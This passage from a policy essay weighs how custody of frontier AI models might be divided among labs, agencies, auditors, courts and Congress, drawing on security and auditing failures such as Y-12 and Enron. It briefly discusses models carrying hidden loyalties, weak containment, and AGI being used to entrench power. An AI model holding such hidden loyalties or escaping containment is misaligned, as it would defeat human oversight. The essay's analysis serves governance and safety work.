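| White House accord | Internal controls | None | Outside auditor, unenforceable | Board committee |
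| California's SB 53 | Disclosure of security practices | None | Public frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Published risk assessments |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination among agencies | None | Demand for incident reports | Coordination among agencies |

None of these arrangements provides restraint. Evaluators might find a secret loyalty in a model or evidence that executives were misusing it, but they would be looking mainly for other things. No second party has the job of approving what the government does with a lab's model. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms came closest to such a check, but it depended on one company's contract. Containment is nearly as neglected. Evaluators can show that a lab's barriers are weak, but nobody can yet supply reliable ones.

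### Who answers for a failure

When several institutions share a job, each can assume that another is doing it. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building where the government stores weapons-grade uranium. One contractor ran the plant and another supplied the guards. Cameras had been broken for months. Federal officials on site knew about the repair backlog but told the Energy Department's inspector general that they thought they could no longer intervene under a new policy of relying on contractors to oversee themselves.

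A division of custody therefore needs one institution answerable for each task, and a rule for what happens if that institution fails to act. If the NSA tested a lab's defenses and found a hole, someone would need the authority to shut off the model until the lab fixed the hole. The rule also has to err on the side of safety, which is why Khan objects to letting a release go ahead when an evaluator runs late.

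### More people with access

Every guard, auditor and judge is another person whom a spy could recruit. Anthropic's trouble in April came through contractors at its vendors, and Teixeira was a computer technician far from any decision-making. If dividing custody brought in thousands of people, the added risk of theft could outweigh the benefit of oversight.

The security risk of dividing custody depends on what each institution receives. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want labs to share their best systems with several parties to prevent a coup. If labs hand over the weights, each recipient becomes another place they could be stolen from. Letting outsiders query the model on the lab's own computers is much safer, although they could still leak what they learned or abuse their access. Splitting a key among institutions adds even less risk, because one stolen share reveals nothing. Evaluators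 checking a model for hidden loyalties may need to examine its weights, but they can do so on the custodian's premises.

### Auditors who depend on the audited

An auditor hired and paid by the lab has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing, and approved the company's accounts the year before it collapsed. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint has the same weakness, and suggests making labs rotate auditors or having someone else choose them. She also asks why private auditors are necessary at all, since there are only about five leading labs and government staff could audit them.

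The labs could still capture government evaluators. CAISI would have to recruit from the labs, because few others have the expertise, and some of those recruits would expect to go back. OpenAI also wants CAISI to work with the companies on its tests of how much AI is speeding up AI development. Khan accepts that CAISI can't avoid needing their help. She would have CAISI keep the final say over its methods, publish them and let independent experts check them. Waiting periods before evaluators could take jobs at a lab would also help, though they would make hiring harder.

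Moving the work into government may also replace one kind of pressure with another. The Justice Department's new task force is supposed to both guide prosecutions of AI misuse and advise on laws that promote the industry without burdensome regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mix of duties.

### One president above every agency

Dividing custody among federal agencies protects citizens much less if one person can direct them all. In the example of the split key, the protection came from the parties' independence, so two agencies that both obey the president in effect hold a single share.

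Agencies under the same president sometimes check each other. In June 1989 the FBI raided the Energy Department's plutonium plant at Rocky Flats, near Denver, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. But a president would have a personal stake in an AGI that could help him stay in power, and no president had such a stake in the waste at Rocky Flats.

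Congress has tried to create independent bodies inside the executive branch, but their independence is weakening. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is one of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for a board that could say no. Trump has also announced that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, another traditionally independent regulator, will soon make companies use the term "super intelligence." The term itself matters little, but the president was announcing a regulator's decision for it. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require a formal process and might violate the First Amendment.

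A second party would therefore have to be outside the executive branch. Congress is one candidate. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate the AI companies' conduct over the past two years, but hearings review conduct only after it has happened. States can sue, as California has, unless Congress takes that power away. Allied governments could hold a share of the key, though American officials would be reluctant to let a foreign government veto a military operation.

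An advantage of leaving the weights with a private lab is that the president does not directly command it. The government can still threaten to invoke the Defense Production Act or cancel the lab's contracts, so the lab's independence is limited.

Federal judges may be the best candidates for a share of custody, because they have life tenure and some already review secret applications. Congress could require a judge's consent before anyone used an AGI to analyze Americans' communications on a large scale, much as it did for national security wiretaps in 1978. The NSA's misstatements to the surveillance court suggest that the judge would need her own technical staff and direct access to the system's logs.
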